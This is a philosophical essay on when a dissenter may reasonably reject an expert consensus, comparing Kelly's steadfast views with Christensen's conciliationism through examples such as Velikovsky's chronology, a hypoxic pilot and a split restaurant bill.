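# Can a strong argument alone justify disagreeing with experts, without explaining why they are wrong?

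## The question, and four things a dissenter may be asked for

The epistemology of disagreement studies how a person's beliefs should change when other people who are at least as well informed believe otherwise. Philosophers have worked on it intensively since about 2005, mostly on disputes between equals. Bryan Frances points out in *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* that they paid much less attention to what someone should believe after accepting a claim and then learning that most specialists reject it. Amateurs have argued about that question at length. On the discussion forum LessWrong, the page *Modest Epistemology* uses that name for the view that one should trust average opinion over one's own even when one has strong arguments, and lists the economist Robin Hanson as its defender and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its opponent.

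The blogger Scott Alexander describes being in this position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. He had read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a new chronology of the ancient Near East that specialists in ancient history reject. The case seemed so plainly right to Alexander that he could hardly bring himself to look for replies.

At this point in the story, he has not read any rebuttals. He is no historian, and he can find no fault in the argument. He can say that the historians are wrong, but not how so many of them came to be wrong. May he believe Velikovsky anyway? Some philosophers would say that a good enough argument is all anyone needs. Others think he must offer something more, but they disagree, often without noticing, about what that is.

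### The terms

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two people both believe that the planet is warming, but one has a credence of 0.95 and the other 0.6, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) counts this as a disagreement, though it grants that the usage is slightly artificial. The scale is useful because a dissenter can lower her credence, say from 0.9 to 0.4, as well as keep her belief or give it up.

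*First-order evidence* bears directly on the disputed claim. *Higher-order evidence* bears on how well someone, including oneself, has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard illustration. Aisha, a pilot, works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. The gauge readings are first-order evidence. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether she calculated correctly and not on how much fuel is in the tank. It would cast the same doubt on her calculation if she had concluded that she would run out, and it gives a colleague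 on the ground who reads the same dials no reason for doubt.

Expert disagreement works somewhat like the altitude, except that it can be evidence of both kinds at once. Whiting shows how this can happen in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, with a detective whose assistant says that the clues point to the butler. The remark is higher-order evidence because it is about the clues. It is also indirect evidence of the butler's guilt, because the assistant probably would not have made it without thinking him guilty. In the same way, the historians' rejection of Velikovsky suggests that his reader has misjudged the book and, less directly, that the ancient past did not go as the book says.

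An *epistemic peer* is someone with the same evidence and ability as you, who is as likely as you are to judge the question correctly. Your sister might be your peer when the two of you try to recall the name of a town from a childhood holiday. An *epistemic superior* is more likely than you to be right. If an ordinary fan would correctly answer questions such as who the greatest baseball player was 80% of the time, and the author of several baseball histories would do so 90% of the time, the author is the fan's superior on those questions. The ranking can change with the question because it depends on background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias as well as intelligence. A brilliant person can therefore be a layperson's inferior on questions about the layperson's own street.

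A *consensus* is agreement among a large majority of the relevant specialists, but not all of them. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, illustrates the difference from unanimity with climate science, where around 97% of specialists accept that humans are causing warming and a few do not. For his own purposes, Frances counts a view as a minority view when, in a field with hundreds of specialists, those who reject it or lean towards rejecting it outnumber those who accept it by about four to one. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 59% held that free will is compatible with determinism, 14% that we have free will of a kind determinism would rule out, and 12% that we have no free will. By Frances's standard, the last two are minority views, or very nearly.

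Finally, an *explanation of expert error* is an account of why the experts went wrong. Robin Hanson gives an everyday example in *Why Be Contrarian?*. Drivers can often choose a better highway exit by using a map than by following official signs, because the officials who choose the signs want to placate residents who would like less traffic near their homes. A driver who knows this can claim that the sign is wrong and also explain why.

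### When a view counts as dissent

A dissenter must first decide who the experts are, which can be harder than weighing their opinion. Luke Muehlhauser discusses this problem in *Is my view contrarian?*, starting with his own atheism. He puts the share of atheists at only 2% of people. Academics who specialize in arguments about God are probably mostly theists, so he dissents from them too. But nearly all of them were theists before they encountered the arguments, since unbelievers rarely make a career of the subject. If philosophers and physicists count as the experts instead, atheism becomes the majority view; 72.8% of philosophers in one survey were atheists. Muehlhauser concedes that this way of choosing experts is getting ad hoc.

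A dissenter who may choose her experts can usually find a group that agrees with her. Hanson calls choosing experts this way "Few Who Study Us Disagree" (discussed below).

Muehlhauser's other example is his belief that artificial general intelligence would most likely turn out extremely badly. An early survey of the hundred most-cited authors in AI suggested that they were somewhat more hopeful. He thought they knew the methods of the day but had mostly not studied the long-run consequences. The people who had studied the consequences had no recognized credential or special record of successful forecasts, and he suspected that they had entered the field because they already took the prospect seriously. Even a well-chosen group's answers can vary from one poll to the next. He cites two polls on when a useful quantum computer would exist, taken two years apart at conferences on the foundations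 of quantum theory. Between the two, the share answering 10 to 25 years fell from 42% to 22%, while the share answering 50 to 100 years rose from zero to 21%.

His working rule is to compare his view with the experts' where an obvious and fairly trustworthy body of them exists, and otherwise to stay very uncertain about how contrarian he is. Holden Karnofsky, in correspondence that Muehlhauser quotes, would skip the definition and look for patterns that ought to worry a person. He worries if most people who have studied a subject more than he has, and who otherwise think as he does, believe he is wrong. He worries less if the people who study it work inside a plainly dysfunctional system with a bad record, but that dysfunction already begins to explain why the experts might be wrong.

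### Four demands

Suppose, then, that the experts exist and are against her. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Against Modesty's Bailey* would have the dissenter consider that the consensus may rest on reasons she has not heard, consider that she has slipped somewhere, rule out both, and then produce specific grounds for rejecting the consensus. It is sensible advice, but it runs together requirements that come apart. One can hold any of these about what she needs:

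- *Rebuttal*: she must know the experts' reasons and be able to answer them.
- *Standing*: she must have some reason, independent of the dispute, to think herself more likely than the experts to be right on this question.
- *Explanation*: she must give a specific account of why the experts erred.
- *Argument alone*: she needs nothing beyond a good argument for the claim.

The economist Scott Sumner, who holds several unpopular views himself, argues in a 2022 Econlib post that dissenters must rebut the experts' objections. He imagines reading an article against the theory of evolution and being unable to think of any objection. Roughly 99% of scientists accept evolution in some form, and presumably they have reasons for dismissing such articles. Sumner says he has no basis for siding with the author until he knows those reasons. The principle comes from G. K. Chesterton's parable of a fence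 across a road, in which a reformer who sees no use in the fence must find out what it is for before he may pull it down. People sometimes send Sumner articles against mainstream climate science. He would be much more impressed if they also sent one explaining why climatologists reject the first article and why their criticism fails.

Sumner applies the test to himself. He would abolish federal deposit insurance for American banks, against the prevailing view among economists, and he says he is willing to hold that position only because he believes he understands why they favour the insurance. Even so, he grants that a rebuttal does not justify full confidence, and that strictly speaking he should put some probability *f* on his own view and 1 − *f* on the consensus.

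How much a rebuttal is worth depends on who judges it, as the rest of Alexander's story shows. He read the replies to Velikovsky, which seemed devastating, then the replies to those replies, which made him feel silly for having doubted, and so on for several more rounds. At every other turn he knew the experts' reasons and had what looked like an answer to them, which is about as well as most amateurs ever do. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but whose theories excluded one another. Noah's flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of the arguments that had convinced him must therefore be false, and if false arguments convince a reader as readily as true ones, his conviction is no evidence either way. Alexander had a rebuttal but no standing, so he deferred to the professors.

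In *Contrarian Excuses*, Robin Hanson asks the dissenter for standing. He argues that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, so a contrarian who hopes for more than the usual credence should point to "strong outside indicators", signs visible from outside the dispute that go along with contrarians being right. He rejects several substitutes. The fact that people laughed at Galileo shows only that contrarians are sometimes right. Having written more detail than one's critics shows little, because advocates nearly always write more than critics do. Counting only critics who have read everything lets advocates keep adding material to read, or keep redefining who is a valid critic. Claiming that the experts are biased is too easy, because one can list many biases that plausibly afflict experts and at least as many that plausibly afflict contrarians.

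Hanson is writing about what outsiders should believe, meaning people with limited attention who have not gone through the argument. The dissenter has gone through it, so his test applies to her only if she ought to rate her own reliability as an outsider would. A defender of her argument can reject that extra premise.

Anyone who accepts the premise still has to say what "independent of the dispute" excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two helpful cases. In the first, a man who is sure that the planet is warming thinks Taylor is as good a judge of the matter as he is, though he has not heard her opinion. Yet he would also say that if she turned out to deny the warming, there would be a 95% chance that he was right and she was wrong. That number comes from his confidence in the warming itself. In the second, Danny and Janice are students who have compared homework for years.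 When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. Their record does not depend on the problem they are now working on, and standing has to rest on something like it. If Danny had instead been right in 60% of the disagreements and Janice in 20%, he would have standing. He could reasonably trust his next answer over hers without seeing her working, rebutting it, or knowing why she makes more mistakes.

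A dissenter can also offer a rebuttal without an explanation of why the experts erred. A reader who finds a division by zero in a celebrated proof knows exactly where the proof fails, but may not know how referees missed it for decades.

An explanation without standing is more common, at least among people who enjoy criticizing institutions. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues that experts often work under bad incentives that no individual can change. Hanson agrees, and adds that medical advisers recommend treatment too often and investment advisers recommend too much active investing. But he denies that this gives a reader reason to think she can pick the right side when experts disagree. She would have to reason better than those experts, and their bad incentives are not evidence that she does.

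Frances pushes the point further. Imagine ten average philosophers who hold thirty different minority views between them, and suppose that prejudice in the profession accounts for the rejection of half of those views. Then the profession regularly misjudges evidence that is freely available to it. The ten belong to that profession, so why expect them to have judged the evidence well? An explanation that indicts the whole field can take the dissenter down with it. (It does so less easily when she was trained somewhere else, though then she faces the usual doubts about amateurs.)

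The remaining standard is a strong argument alone. The young reader of Velikovsky thought he had one, and he met none of the other standards, which is a reason to doubt this one. It is more plausible when a person with little mathematics is shown a slick "proof" that the positive integers add up to −1/12. She can reasonably go on believing that they do not, even though she cannot find the mistake. Frances calls this the Moorean move, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. One keeps a belief because it is far better supported than some premise of the argument against it, even if one cannot say which premise. He allows the move for beliefs such as "there are trees in North America", but thinks it nearly always fails for minority views in philosophy, because they have nothing like that support. A specialist who dismisses a dissenter's argument without finishing it may reasonably be making the same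 move.

### That the experts erred, and why

Call the disputed claim *P*. If *P* is true and the experts deny it, the experts are wrong. The dissenter can reach that conclusion from her argument for *P* and a survey of their opinions, without looking into their training or incentives. If she is certain that they deny *P* and gives *P* a credence of 0.9, she must also give 0.9 to their being wrong. But then their being wrong cannot support *P*, because it is the same claim in other words. If she answers the question "what about all those experts?" with "they are mistaken", she is only repeating her claim that *P* is true.

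We cannot infer from *P* and the survey why the experts are wrong. *P* and the survey fit equally well with a prejudice that runs through the profession, a crucial document that few of its members have seen, or a mistake in the textbook they all learned from. They also fit with flawless reasoning from misleading evidence, so "erred" here means that the experts believe something false and leaves open whether they reasoned badly. Frances argues that one usually needs evidence other than *P* and the survey to believe reasonably that bias has warped a field's judgment. He allows an exception for someone so sure of *P* that she rules out every explanation except bias. He finds her inference rational but doubts that she was justified in being so sure of *P* in the first place, when so few specialists agree with her.

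The two questions are still connected. If the experts are wrong, they went wrong in some way, known or unknown. So once the survey is in, the probability of *P* equals the combined probability of all the ways they could have gone wrong about it:

$$\Pr(P \mid D) = \sum_i \Pr(W_i \mid D)$$

Here *D* is the fact that the experts deny *P*, and the *W*s are mutually exclusive ways they could be mistaken, including "some way nobody has thought of". Suppose the dissenter gives a probability of 0.05 to bias, 0.05 to missing evidence, 0.1 to a shared technical mistake and 0.1 to everything else. The total is 0.3, so she cannot consistently keep *P* at 0.9. To stay that confident in *P*, she doesn't need to know which explanation is true, but she does have to think it likely that one of them is.

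She could restore consistency by changing either number. The steadfast view holds that a person may sometimes keep their confidence because their first-order reasons are good. On this view, she may raise the 0.3 to 0.9 because of the argument, even if most of the increase goes to "some way nobody has thought of". Conciliationists hold that disagreement with apparent peers or superiors generally requires a substantial loss of confidence, so they would have her lower the 0.9.

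## The steadfast case: good reasons are enough

The best-known defence of keeping one's confidence despite disagreement comes from Thomas Kelly (2005). In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, he imagines two equals, or *epistemic peers*, who study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. He argues that if one of them has read the evidence correctly, she may go on believing exactly as before. Her peer should change his mind, and should have done so before they met, because the evidence was already against him. This is the *right-reasons view*, the strongest form of the steadfast view.

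Kelly concedes early on that I should give other people's opinions considerable weight if they have evidence I lack, have studied the evidence more carefully, or are less biased about it, unless I have a compensating advantage. So the argument doesn't help a layperson who has read one book on ancient chronology. At most it covers someone who knows what the specialists know, such as a historian who disagrees with her colleagues or an amateur who has caught up.

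### The argument from right reasons

Kelly starts from the idea that what a body of evidence supports does not depend on how anyone reads it. This is hard to deny, since a DNA report doesn't become weaker evidence when a juror misunderstands it.

Kelly adds that when two people have all the same evidence, each learns from the other's opinion only how the other read that evidence. In daily life, by contrast, another person's opinion is often a sign that she knows something we don't. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes's rule and have common knowledge of one another's opinions cannot disagree. Kelly replies that sharing prior probabilities amounts to agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show. Two people who have the same evidence and still disagree never had that agreement, so the theorem does not apply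 to them.

The conclusion follows if we add one more premise, which is the most disputed. It says that if you already have the evidence, learning how someone else read it gives you no further reason to believe or disbelieve the claim itself. Kelly supports this only tentatively. Suppose you believe a hypothesis for certain reasons, and I know them all. You wouldn't list "I believe it" among your reasons, so if I add your belief to my own list, I seem to be counting your reasons twice. He compares an insurance company that charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If the company knew how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would learn nothing more about the risk from her age. Statisticians would say that her driving *screens off* her age. Perhaps having your evidence screens off your opinion in the same way.

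Kelly says this is not decisive, and the comparison does have a gap. The insurer knows how the teenager drives, whereas the two peers know what their evidence is but disagree about what it supports. An insurer who had seen the teenager drive only once, in fog, would be unsure how well she drives and should still consider her age.

He therefore has a fallback argument in case the opinions do count. The peers would then have their original evidence, plus one opinion for the hypothesis and one against. If the two opinions weigh the same, the hypothesis that was more probable on the original evidence is still more probable, and the person who got it right need not become agnostic.

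What entitles her to assume that she is the one who got it right? Kelly answers that peers are equal in ability and information, which leaves open how well each of them did this time. Two chess players of equal strength do not always draw. She need not think herself cleverer than her peer or less likely to slip in future. She need only assume that "on this particular occasion I have done a better job". (In chess, though, both players can see who won.)

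### Dissenters who might have existed

Kelly has another argument, which does not depend on double-counting. Suppose a tyrant has killed everyone who would have disagreed with you. Their deaths do not make your belief any better justified, so actual disagreement is not always more worrying than merely possible disagreement. But the mere possibility of disagreement is no reason for doubt, since a madman could disagree with anything. According to Kelly, a possible dissenter should worry you only if she could give good reasons. You can weigh those reasons without her, so her disagreement gives you no further reason to doubt your belief.

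Kelly's main illustration is Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Kelly supposes that philosophers divide about evenly between taking one box and taking both. Then he imagines a world with the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to favour taking one box, for no deep reason. He finds it extremely dubious that a careful student who reads all the arguments in that world should reach a different view from the one she would reach in ours, because she can imagine our world, where people as able as her teachers take both boxes. He adds that hardly any philosopher really doubts that other people have minds, and that nobody treats this agreement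 as an objection to the sceptic's arguments.

The weak point in Kelly's argument is the phrase "for no deep reason". If each of twenty philosophers were as likely to take one box as two, all twenty would take one box about once in a million tries. A student who found them unanimous should suspect that the case for one box is stronger than it looks to her. Kelly stipulates that it isn't, but she doesn't know that. A merely possible dissenter gives her no evidence about how strong the case is, since somebody might have dissented from any view. Kelly is right that the absence of dissenters shouldn't reassure us when we know that a tyrant removed them, but it doesn't follow that a real dissenter adds no evidence.

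### Can doubts about one's reasoning override one's reasons?

Other defences of standing firm begin with a single reasoner, like Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia. Suppose her fuel calculation was correct. If she may stay confident in it despite her altitude, presumably a person who has read the evidence correctly may stay confident when a colleague disagrees. This argument depends heavily on *epistemic akrasia*, believing something while thinking that the belief is probably irrational.

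Michael Titelbaum's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, rests on the premise that akrasia, which here means holding a belief you think is irrational, is itself irrational. Suppose rationality requires Aisha to believe she has enough fuel, but she comes to think rationality forbids that belief. She is akratic if she keeps the belief and violates the requirement if she drops it. Either way she is irrational, so she must have gone wrong somewhere in reaching her opinion about rationality. Titelbaum's slogan is that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He allows that she may be unsure what situation she is in, but not that she may be rationally mistaken about what her situation requires.

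Critics attack the premise that bans akrasia, and Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock shows why. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. It points to 20. She can't see this precisely, so she should be most confident of 20 and a little less confident of 19 and 21. But she can work out that if the hand is at 19 or 21, she ought to be less confident of 20 than she is. So she should think her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, yet keep it. Several philosophers conclude that akrasia is sometimes rational. Others reply that nobody can be rationally uncertain about her own evidence in this way.

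A conciliationist can also accept the ban and resist Titelbaum by saying that once Aisha has read the altimeter, rationality no longer requires her to be confident about the fuel. In that case, Aisha makes no mistake about rationality when she loses confidence.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that the requirement survives. Suppose that the gauges and maps entail that Aisha has enough fuel. The altimeter only adds to her evidence, so her total evidence still entails it. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, then anyone who tells Aisha to suspend judgment is telling her to break that rule. One could add an exception to the rule, but she might get evidence that she had misapplied the new rule too, and then it would need another exception. Ranking the rules raises the same problem, because she might get evidence that she had misapplied the ranking. Lasonen-Aarnio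 objects that nobody could grasp a single master rule that gave the right response to every situation, and that such a rule would have to be immune to this kind of doubt. If some rule has to be immune, it might as well be the ordinary one that told Aisha to trust her gauges.

Her most disputed premise is that the master rule is no improvement. Darren Bradley defends such a rule, while David Christensen, a leading conciliationist, accepts that the requirements conflict. Christensen thinks Aisha cannot satisfy all of them and that losing confidence is the best she can do.

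Brian Weatherson gives the position its most general form, which he calls *normative externalism*. What people should do or believe depends on the standards that are actually correct, whatever they think the standards are. For Aisha, this means that her evidence about fuel settles what she should believe about fuel, and no further rule requires this belief to match her opinion of how well she reasoned. The most disputed premise is that no such rule exists, because this makes akrasia rational. Sophie Horowitz objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that if Aisha may trust her calculation on one flight while doubting her reasoning, she may do so on many flights, each time believing that she got the right answer. She could then draw the absurd conclusion, from her record of successes, that the altitude never affected her.

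These defences of standing firm can't be combined into a stronger case, because they conflict over akrasia. Titelbaum's defence requires akrasia to be irrational. Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio would let Aisha be sure about the fuel while doubting her reasoning, so they need akrasia to be rational at least sometimes.

### Right, Wrong and Wronger

By 2010 Kelly had partly changed his mind. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* still argues against the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference, but Kelly no longer thinks that someone who has read the evidence correctly may ignore her peers.

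Two peers, Right and Wrong, have the same substantial evidence about a hypothesis, and it supports a credence of 0.2. Right has a credence of 0.2, and Wrong has 0.8. If they split the difference, both move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that Wrong should come down a long way, and he even thinks Right should go up a little, but he finds it implausible that each must move by the same 0.3. The average would still have been 0.5 if the evidence had supported 0.8, so the evidence they both studied plays no part in the calculation.

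In another dispute the evidence supports only 0.3, and both peers badly overrate it. Wrong has a credence of 0.7 and Wronger has 0.9. They meet, recite the same feeble considerations to each other, and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view this is now the reasonable credence for both, although neither was reasonable before and neither has learned anything new about the subject. Wrong even has to become more confident. (Christensen's reply is that someone who does every step properly is still more rational than someone who averages after a blunder.)

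Kelly then applies averaging to a single person. If opinions alone determine what two or three peers should believe, they ought to determine it for one person too. But then someone who arrives at a credence of 0.7 without knowing anyone else's opinion is reasonable to hold it, however badly she reasoned. The same would be true had she arrived at 0.6, so there would be no difference between believing something and believing it rationally.

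He replaces averaging with the *total evidence view*, on which rational belief depends on both the first-order and the higher-order evidence, though he offers no formula for combining them. When peers are equally confident on opposite sides, he thinks their opinions still count as part of the total evidence. Together they favour neither side, so they bring the reasonable credence closer to 0.5. Right and Wrong should therefore both end up between 0.2 and 0.5. Kelly gives no new figure for Wrong and Wronger. Since both favour the hypothesis, the reasonable credence presumably rises above 0.3, but two misreadings are not enough to make it 0.8.

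How much weight the other person's answer deserves depends on the case. If you work out that each diner owes $43 and your equally numerate friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can more or less ignore him. In another example, two people add up ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out, forgetting each number as they go. One gets 5,863 and the other 5,883. Here Kelly would have them split the difference, because they no longer remember the numbers and have only their two answers to go on.

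That example raises a problem for the many dissenters who remember that a book convinced them but can no longer reconstruct its argument. They have lost the first-order evidence that was supposed to justify their disagreement, and have only their own past opinion to set against the experts' opinions.

### One dissenter against many

Kelly argues that even someone who has judged an argument correctly should lose some confidence when others disagree. In Kelly's example, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and recognizes that her proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure that none of them influences another. Each studies it carefully and calls it unsound, until the whole profession agrees that it is. Kelly says it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, because her colleagues' judgment is evidence even though it is misleading. And if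 she must be less confident after hearing from all of them, she must be at least somewhat less confident after hearing from the first. Otherwise she could stay just as certain after each later conversation too.

He acknowledges in a note that this departs from what he wrote in 2005. His reason is that nobody has an infallible view of her own performance. Someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk may weigh every consideration correctly, but being drunk still gives her a reason to be less sure of her choice.

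Kelly does not say how far the mathematician's confidence should fall. He does say that each new peer adds an opinion without changing the first-order evidence, so opinions make up a growing share of the total evidence. With enough peers, he says, their opinions swamp the first-order evidence "into virtual insignificance", whether the peers are unanimous, evenly split or anything in between. He accepts the implication that if a large number of generally reliable people independently commit the same fallacy, it will typically be reasonable for them to believe its conclusion after comparing notes.

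Once enough peers have independently judged against a dissenter, Kelly's total evidence view has practically the same implications as the equal weight view. Even a flawless argument then does almost nothing to justify her continued disagreement. Kelly doesn't say how many peers are enough, so she cannot tell from his account whether it takes twenty or two hundred.

How much protection she gets depends on how independently people formed their views. Kelly points out that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. He also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe that this was an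 accident. Kelly concludes that Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides. A student who follows an excellent teacher may be more reliable than one who thinks for herself, but her belief adds nothing to the evidence that the teacher's belief already provided. Even when two people have never met, their agreement gives me only one piece of evidence if I know in advance that they will respond to the evidence in the same way.

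Five hundred specialists who learned their subject from a few teachers may therefore provide much less evidence than five hundred independent specialists would. The same applies to the dissenter's allies, and to the dissenter herself if she took her argument from someone else on trust.

### The person who is wrong and just as sure

Wrong can say everything Right can. He has the evidence, it seems to him to support 0.8, and he thinks his normally reliable peer has made a mistake this time. If both try to follow the rule "stand by the correct reading", neither will change their mind. Critics object that Right is therefore no more entitled to her confidence than Wrong is to his.

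Kelly replies that how entitled a person feels to her opinion does not determine how justified she is, because bad reasoning can feel the same as good reasoning. Someone who recognizes what the evidence supports is still better justified in her opinion about it than someone who only thinks he does. Recognizing what the evidence supports does not always require further evidence that you are right. For example, everything you know, taken together, supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon. You can see that it does, and you can't be relying on extra evidence, because "everything you know" already includes all your evidence.

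Kelly doesn't like to call this externalism, since he counts only considerations that the person is aware of. But it shares the main externalist idea that a norm can be correct even if we cannot always tell whether we are following it. A speed limit, for example, still applies to a driver whose speedometer is broken. Conciliationists need this idea too, because a person can feel sure about who her peers are, be wrong, and so split the difference with the wrong people. If a norm were correct only when we could always notice ourselves misapplying it, hardly any norm of belief would be correct.

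So the objection shows that the steadfast view is poor advice, but does not refute it as an account of who is being reasonable. Suppose twenty amateurs each find what looks like a decisive argument against a consensus, and only one of the arguments really is decisive. On the right-reasons view, only the amateur who found that argument may believe her conclusion, but all twenty will think they are in her position. Knowing this would not have helped Scott Alexander while he read Velikovsky.

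Miriam Schoenfield separates the best plan to *follow* from the best plan to *make*. If you must leave the house at 10:30 and always run late, the best plan to follow is "leave at 10:30", but the best one to make may be "leave at 10". Similarly, "believe what the evidence supports" may be the best plan for anyone who would follow it perfectly, while people who often misread evidence do better with "lose confidence when informed people disagree". Lasonen-Aarnio grants something similar in later work. She thinks that Aisha breaks no requirement by staying confident, but shows a disposition likely to serve her badly in the long run, since a pilot who has it will eventually be confident while hypoxic.

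### Stubborn or spineless

In *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin (2010) is dissatisfied with both camps. She imagines two equally able palaeontologists, Jack, who thinks the Neanderthals died out, and Jill, who thinks they evolved into later hominids with living descendants. As Elgin reads Kelly, Jack may conclude that Jill has reasoned badly simply because she disagrees, even though he can find no flaw in her reasoning, and Jill may conclude the same about him. Elgin calls this stubborn. It also deprives them of a way to catch their own mistakes, because a disagreement they can dismiss so easily gives them no reason to recheck their reasoning.

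This fairly describes what would happen if they both tried to follow Kelly's 2005 view. But it isn't quite fair to Kelly, who would typically let only the one who read the evidence correctly stand firm.

Elgin also rejects conciliationism, which she calls spineless. If Jack and Jill suspend judgment whenever a peer disagrees, they will have to do so about Neanderthal tools, communities and diseases as well, and the field will have few premises left to reason from. She argues that nobody can believe or stop believing at will, so she asks instead what people should *accept*, meaning what they should be willing to use as a premise in their inquiries. Where the evidence is equivocal and both sides are competent, she thinks rivals may help the field by continuing to accept opposed views, because each side then develops its own view as far as it can. The article *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*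 defends her with evidence from psychology, including a 2001 study in which groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate.

Elgin's conditions are strict enough that Bill and Beth, who know almost nothing about economics and disagree about whether Liberia weakens the dollar, should both give up their views. Her argument suits rival schools within a field much better than a lone outsider. It also gives a dissenter a reason to keep developing a view, which is different from a reason to think it true.

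### Whether the dissenter owes an explanation

The philosopher David Lewis believed that there are infinitely many other worlds, each as real as ours. Peter van Inwagen disagreed with Lewis on several philosophical questions and could not persuade him. Elgin reports that van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked and that he could not put into words. Van Inwagen was trying to explain an expert's error, but his explanation is not very convincing. Elgin, who also rejects Lewis's worlds, thinks it exceedingly unlikely that she has any such insight. She cannot refute Lewis and says only that she finds it impossible to believe in his worlds.

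On the right-reasons view, if the arguments supported van Inwagen's position, then Lewis misjudged them, and van Inwagen could reasonably think so without knowing or guessing how it happened. The dissenter doesn't need an *Explanation* of why the experts went wrong, or *Standing*, meaning independent reasons to trust herself over them. She does need something close to *Rebuttal*. Kelly says the threat to her belief is the possibility that the other side has good reasons she has failed to appreciate, so she has to know those reasons and weigh them correctly.

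The total evidence view does not require her to explain the experts' error either, but it gives her a motive to investigate how they came to agree. If she can show that most of them got their opinion from the same few teachers, their number counts for less and her own reasons make up more of the total evidence. This would not explain why the experts are wrong, because people can learn a true belief from their teachers as easily as a false one.

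## The conciliationist case: unexplained disagreement is evidence of one's own mistake

A dissenter who relies on her argument alone can dismiss the experts by reasoning that *P* is true, so they are wrong about *P*, so she can ignore them. But anyone who is sure of anything can reason this way against any number of experts, however bad the original argument was.

Conciliationists deny that a strong argument alone justifies disagreeing with experts. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the principle behind this view *Independence*. When I assess someone else's opinion about *P* to decide whether to change my own, my assessment must not depend on "the reasoning behind my initial belief". Christensen thinks this principle is what separates conciliationists from the steadfast camp. Everyone agrees that I may discount a person who is drunk, biased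 or ignorant of the evidence, but only the steadfast camp lets me discount her because my own reasoning on the disputed question shows that she got it wrong.

### Mental Math

In Christensen's main example, you and a friend are splitting a restaurant bill. You agree to add a 20% tip, divide the total equally and round up to the next dollar, and each of you works out the share mentally. You have done this for years, and whenever you disagreed, you checked with a calculator and found that each of you was right equally often. Neither of you is unusually tired tonight or has had more wine than the other. You get $43 and she gets $45. Even most opponents of conciliationism concede that you should now be much less sure of $43 and think it hardly more likely than $45.

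Suppose the bill was $71.20. Half of that is $35.60, the tip adds $7.12, and the total of $42.72 rounds up to $43. You were right, but you should still have lost confidence, because her answer was evidence about whether you had done the arithmetic properly.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, points out that the disagreement is as much evidence of a slip on your part as on hers. That $45 seems wrong to you is therefore not enough to show that she made the mistake. Similarly, if your watch shows 4:10 and a friend's watch, of the same make and with an equally good record, shows 4:20, you have reason to distrust both. The fact that one of them is yours is no reason to trust it more.

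He also describes two equally good weather forecasters who are about to study the same data. They ask in advance who would be more likely to have made a mistake if one of them put the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Both should answer that they would be equally likely. When this then happens, the first forecaster has convincing reasoning for 55%, but she knew beforehand that she would, so it gives her no new reason to favour herself.

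Kelly's early view allows whoever read the evidence correctly to stand firm, so if you calculated correctly, you could stick to your answer of $43 however many people disagreed. Christensen imagines seventeen dinner companions, all excellent at arithmetic, who agree on a different figure. He thinks it would be grossly irrational to remain just as confident in yours, even if you happened to be right.

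### Doubt without a slip

Disagreement is one of several ways to learn that you may have made a mistake. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen, 2026) describes Jocko, who does a calculation in a sealed chamber and is confident of the result. The experimenters then tell him that the oxygen in the chamber is low enough to make him hypoxic, which puts him in the same position as Aisha, the pilot. Jocko could insist that his mind is strong enough to reason well without oxygen. If he is more modest about his abilities, he will think it fairly likely that he made a mistake and become much less confident, even if his calculation was correct.

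Christensen considers a doctor who works out a patient's dosage and then learns that someone had given her a drug that makes 99% of people botch such calculations. He says she is obviously morally required to have a colleague check the dosage, even if she is among the 1% who still calculate correctly. He thinks this is because she cannot rationally be confident enough in her figure to act on it.

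Kelly replies that none of this requires a special principle. People should believe what their total evidence supports, and once the doctor learns about the drug, her total evidence no longer supports her figure. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, asks why it no longer does, and compares two maths tests. The first is multiple choice, with the right answers spread randomly over five letters. Before reading question 8, you have a credence of 0.2 that the right answer is C, which is 15. Then you read the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and become practically certain that C is right. In the second test, you write in the answer yourself. You write 15, then learn that you had taken a drug that leaves people right only 20% of the time on such questions. Your credence should fall to about 0.2.

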